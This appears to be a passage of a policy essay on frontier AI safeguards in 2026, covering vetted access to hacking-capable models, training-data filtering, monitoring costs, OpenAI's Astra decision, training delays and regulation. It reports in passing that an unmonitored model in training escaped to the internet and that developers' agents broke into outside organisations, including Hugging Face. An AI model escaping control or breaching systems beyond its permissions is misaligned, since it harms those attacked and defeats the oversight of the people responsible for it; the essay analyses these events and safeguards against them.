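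Much of the repair work doesn't need a restricted model. CyberScoop reports that Claude Security, a product that ran on the publicly available Opus 4.8, helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, patching 10,000 flaws would take about 14 weeks. The Glasswing flaws are different and may be harder to fix, but the comparison suggests that a lead of several months could be long enough to fix many of them.

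### When open models catch up

The strongest objection to vetted access is that attackers can wait for an open-weight model with the same skill, which they can use without an account that a developer could close. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones by about four months, and AISI estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks. Anthropic itself said in June that it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing to 150 organizations in more than 15 countries*.

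Anthropic's defence of Fable 5 also supports the objection, because one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from Moonshot's largely open-weight Kimi family. For skills at that level, strict checks on Anthropic's customers inconvenience defenders and do little to stop anyone else. Vetting makes sense only for capabilities that the restricted model has and open models lack, and developers should relax it as open models catch up.

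The value of the delay depends on what defenders can finish before it ends. Suppose open-weight models match a restricted model after six months. If defenders use the restricted model to find a browser flaw in the first month, the browser's maker can fix it within days or weeks and update most users automatically. An attacker who finds the same flaw with an open model five months later will have few targets left. Defenders can also use the time to study the model's methods of attack and set up alarms for them.

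A hospital scanner whose manufacturer has gone out of business may never get a security fix. Publishing a fix can also make things worse for organisations that don't install it, since attackers can study it to work out what was wrong. For old equipment, a few extra months help mainly if the owner uses them to disconnect it from the network.

The benefit can continue as long as closed developers stay ahead, because each new restricted model gives defenders early access to capabilities that attackers will soon have. But if each model finds new flaws before people have patched the last batch, the backlog will grow and early access will help less each time.

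Delay does little against fraud, because a convincing email exploits no software flaw that anyone could patch.

A delay helps less in biology, because defences against an engineered virus take years to build. Postponing the danger by half a year is still worthwhile, but the defences may be little better by the end of it. The case for restricting help with biology therefore depends more on keeping it restricted, which open-weight models could make impossible.

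Far fewer people need help with dangerous viruses than with software flaws, and most of them probably work for institutions that a developer can check. Anthropic has a separate verification programme for life scientists, and approval for hacking work doesn't loosen its biology safeguards. A similar restriction on specialised biological software, such as programs that design proteins, would work only until someone could rebuild the software from published papers and data. Coding agents could shorten that time even if they refused to answer questions about weapons.

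### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

The developer of an open-weight model can't vet its users, but it can remove dangerous material from the training data. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the weights and teaches the model to withhold it, which is why people can undo it cheaply. If the model never learned how to make a virus more dangerous, a jailbreak can't extract that knowledge.

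The filtering is fairly simple. Software scans the training text for signs of dangerous biology, such as technical terms, and a classifier then selects which of the flagged documents to leave out. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models of about 7 billion weights with and without this material. The filtered models resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text on biological threats, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. That is far better protection than refusals, though a state or a well-funded group could train on more text, and much larger models may be able to work out some of what the filter removed.

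The filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt. This matters a great deal for agents, because an agent with a browser can look up the missing papers. Filtering therefore protects best where the knowledge is hard to find or takes long training to absorb, and much less where a few public documents would supply it.

Filtering training data is also a poor fit for hacking. A model learns to exploit software largely from the same code and manuals that teach it to write and repair software, so a filter that removed its ability to hack would probably also ruin its ability to program. In biology, a developer can leave out a narrow set of topics and keep most of the science. But to serve a vetted vaccine researcher who needs those topics, the developer would have to train a second model that includes them and protect its weights from theft.

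## Will developers bear the cost of these safeguards?

Developers have given up a fair amount for safety, but mostly after something went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic have both kept the option of doing less if their rivals do. In 2026, OpenAI twice stopped training some of its best models and held back a new one, while Anthropic delayed training its next model. The training delays lasted weeks, but security that could stop a determined state attacker might slow research for years.

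### Money, computing power and time

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what extreme security would cost. In a footnote to AI Lab Watch's advice to companies, Stein-Perlman suggests $10 billion to build it, another $10 billion a year to run it, and a 75 per cent slowdown in research as an example of a reasonable maximum. These figures are his own judgement.

Slower research would probably hurt a developer more than the bill for extreme security. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* puts the proceeds of Anthropic's November stock market flotation at $81 billion, enough to build extreme security and run it for seven years at Stein-Perlman's price. But research would run at a quarter of the usual speed, and Amodei says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If a company with a three-month lead slowed down that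 much and its rival didn't, the rival would catch up in four months.

Monitoring is one of the few safeguards with a published figure for the extra computing it needs. OpenAI estimates in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the inference (the computing used to run a model rather than train it) that it covers. If monitored work uses 40 per cent of a company's computing power, monitoring takes another 8 per cent. In *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) calls OpenAI's overhead "a fifth of the machine", which would be right only if OpenAI monitored everything its computers did. OpenAI says the overhead varies a lot between workloads. Anthropic's latest filters for questions about weapons add less than 1 per cent, so filtering answers can take far less computing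 than monitoring agents.

OpenAI also admits to "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding its research systems, but gives no figure. Its staff had to examine research workloads one by one before letting them resume, and in mid-August a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, so other research presumably waited longer.

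These safeguards also burden customers. When Astra's monitoring interrupts legitimate work, OpenAI may let someone using ChatGPT or Codex review the action and continue. But if a customer's own software is calling the model, the task stops, and a company that has built a product on the model has to explain the failure to its users.

The effect on staff goodwill is harder to predict. Researchers may resent rules about whom they can talk to and what they can run. But Business Standard, citing Axios, reports that employees at Anthropic and OpenAI have questioned whether their most advanced unreleased models can be released safely. A company that skimped on safeguards might lose such employees.

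### Promises that take effect at a threshold

Companies have tried to commit to some of these costs in advance through safety frameworks, which are published policies that name a dangerous ability and set out the safeguards a company must have once a model has it. Stein-Perlman likes this approach because people who disagree about the risk can still agree on the policy. Someone who doubts that models will ever be able to design a weapon loses little by promising safeguards in case they can.

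Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a model that reaches the "High" level in a field such as cybersecurity needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. A Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders reviews OpenAI's reports on what the model can do and how well the safeguards work, then recommends whether to go ahead. Top management can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

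OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards at the High level to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of that version, calls this standard "super vague" and says it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. Because OpenAI both sets the test and judges the result, a company under commercial pressure could comply with the framework and still settle for weak safeguards.

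Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy also ties safeguards to what a model can do, and it used to include a pledge to pause development if the safeguards weren't adequate. Anthropic dropped that pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. According to Semafor's report, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version relies heavily on published risk reports and safety roadmaps, which help outsiders judge what Anthropic is doing but don't oblige it to stop.

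OpenAI had made a comparable exception ten months earlier. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI had previously said it wouldn't release any model above medium risk.

Both exceptions make some sense. If a dangerous model is already on sale, withholding a second one prevents less harm, and a pause that only hands the lead to a careless rival may make things worse. But if every company adopts an exception like OpenAI's, the least careful one can set the standard for all of them. Anthropic's exception would also lift its pledge when the race is close, which is when a company is most tempted to cut corners.

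### Astra and the Critical level

GPT-6 Astra was the first model to test what OpenAI would do at Critical, the top level of its scale. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working exploits for them without human help, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal.

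On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out such capabilities. Without waiting for proof, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and extended monitoring to all use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working exploits. Since Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol and, during the test, found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In sessions led by experts, it also broke through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system.

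On 1 September OpenAI designated Astra as Critical and, in the same announcement, judged its safeguards good enough for release. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), the company had designed the extra safety work to stop both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI made Astra generally available within days but limited its most advanced hacking functions to a small group of testers.

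OpenAI's response is decent evidence that a framework can change what a company does. OpenAI acted on a suspicion, accepted several weeks of delay and withheld functions that customers would have paid for. But OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient, only 25 days after the first warning. It was also preparing to revise the framework at the time. Constantin notes that most of the document dates from December 2023.

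The framework's safeguards can also come too late. It requires them during development, but Astra already had the abilities in question by the time the tests detected them. A company can avoid this by acting on a forecast, if the forecast is good. OpenAI's forecast in July was not good enough. Constantin reports that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring on the model that escaped because, according to chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated the model's abilities.

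### Five delays

Anthropic had the longest training delay on record in 2026. It was also the only delay in the table that, by the company's account, did not follow a particular incident or test result.

| Company | What it held back | How long | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in and Astra's hacking ability |
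| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Until 28 August | The same |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days from September | A model in training had reached the internet |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Still held back in mid-November | More time to meet safety standards |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Better security and alignment |

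In November, OpenAI disclosed how long the September stop had lasted and acknowledged that its new requirements were slowing releases. It had also deactivated the unreleased model that played a key part in the July break-in, according to Fortune. These sacrifices were real but fairly narrow, because OpenAI continued smaller training runs during the August pause and added most of the new safeguards only after its agents had broken into another company.

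Amodei says Anthropic chose to delay training a new model "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". This is the best example of a company making a sacrifice for safety before it had to, although Anthropic had plenty of warning, because its agents had breached outside organisations earlier in the year. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company also moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Those employees could otherwise have done work that brings in money.

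The delay looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is now working. METR estimated in November that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, one year brings as much progress as two years did before. A year with six weeks lost would still bring about 1.8 years' worth of progress at the old pace, and the delay affects only the first stage of training for one model.

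Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced it. One day's trading in a newly listed company is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that investors will punish a developer for waiting.

Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) claims that Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at flagging misuse. If that is right, stopping releases may cost more than delaying training, because it affects sales now, while a training delay postpones future income. Freedom Bunker also reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

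### Whether restraint can last

Suppose two developers would each spend six weeks on better security if the other did the same. A developer that does this alone falls six weeks behind. Since neither can easily check what the other is doing, both may skip the work. Commercial competition can therefore weaken safeguards that every company would prefer to have.

OpenAI describes its position in similar terms. In a proposal for shared safety standards, it argues that its training pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it has to make such choices without knowing whether other developers apply comparable standards. OpenAI has an interest in stressing how much it gave up, but the exceptions in its 2025 framework and in Anthropic's 2026 policy are what one would expect if this argument is right.

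Amodei (2026) accepts in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a race to the bottom is real, but thinks the "race to the top" that Orr described can counteract it. His best example is hiring. When candidates choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the press can have a similar effect.

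A recent case partly supports this claim. In September Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of its employees, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Two months later OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four firms can get access to internal models, source code, training data and the researchers responsible.

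However, thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised. Apollo, for instance, will have six people at OpenAI for four months. It can publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential evidence. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. So the practice spread quickly but weakened as it spread. Leaders can presumably spread bad norms too, and a company that drops a pledge gives its rivals an excuse to drop theirs.

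The race to the top has another drawback. Amodei concedes that it works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic therefore draws other companies into racing on capability as well as safety. He doesn't think this is worthwhile, because he considers Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. He adds that, by Amodei's account, the approach still works for a company in second place.

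Anthropic's newest rule gives a rough idea of how much a developer will give up on its own. When it trains a model that advances the frontier, it now waits 14 days before using the model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days, so Anthropic is accepting 16 to 23 per cent of the delay he would impose on everyone. He may be right to stop there, since a longer wait would put Anthropic behind without slowing anyone else. But the gap shows the limits of voluntary action, which Amodei himself says will not be enough.

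### What the law requires

The law now covers both security and misuse, but it leaves developers much discretion. Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the largest general-purpose models must test them against attack, assess and reduce severe risks, and report serious incidents. They must also provide "adequate" cybersecurity for the model and the hardware it runs on. "Adequate" could mean SL2 or SL4 on RAND's scale, and SL4 would cost billions of dollars more if Stein-Perlman's guess about the cost of SL5 is even roughly right.

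California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets this law and the EU's code of practice, covering cyberattacks, dangerous weapons and harmful manipulation, among other risks. The company's *Preparedness Framework* still applies where OpenAI goes further than the law requires, and the two documents can define catastrophic risk differently. OpenAI's handling of Astra therefore depended heavily on its own policy, which it can change.

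New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will require independent audits from 2028. If the auditors get enough access, they could help with the main weakness in the Astra decision, which was that OpenAI assessed its own safeguards. Much could change before then, since Astra went from a first warning to release in under a month.

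The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading developers signed in September, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. It may still have some influence, since OpenAI cited its commitments under the accord when it announced its outside evaluators.

Lawsuits may matter more than the accord. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". ITPro also quotes his claim that OpenAI puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims yet, but a large judgment would make it more expensive for developers to neglect safeguards.

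Amodei wants to go further and require a risk assessment before a company trains a new frontier model, as well as testing by the government or licensed outsiders. The authorities could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Brivael Le Pogam, the co-founder of an AI video company, objects that such rules would let established developers write the law and shut out competitors, and that Amodei says nothing about how to control the officials in charge. The danger is real, although rules that applied only to the most capable models would spare most smaller companies.

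Lifland (2026) makes nearly the opposite complaint in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, so a national law would probably need an international agreement behind it. His argument depends on alignment being that hard. For model security and misuse filters, a few months of work can achieve a good deal, so a national law could help even if China did not join.

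OpenAI's proposal would have companies prove that their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to pass an agreed level of capability. OpenAI favours setting these levels using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its own models' scores, but they come from its internal code and outsiders can't verify them. The proposal also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.
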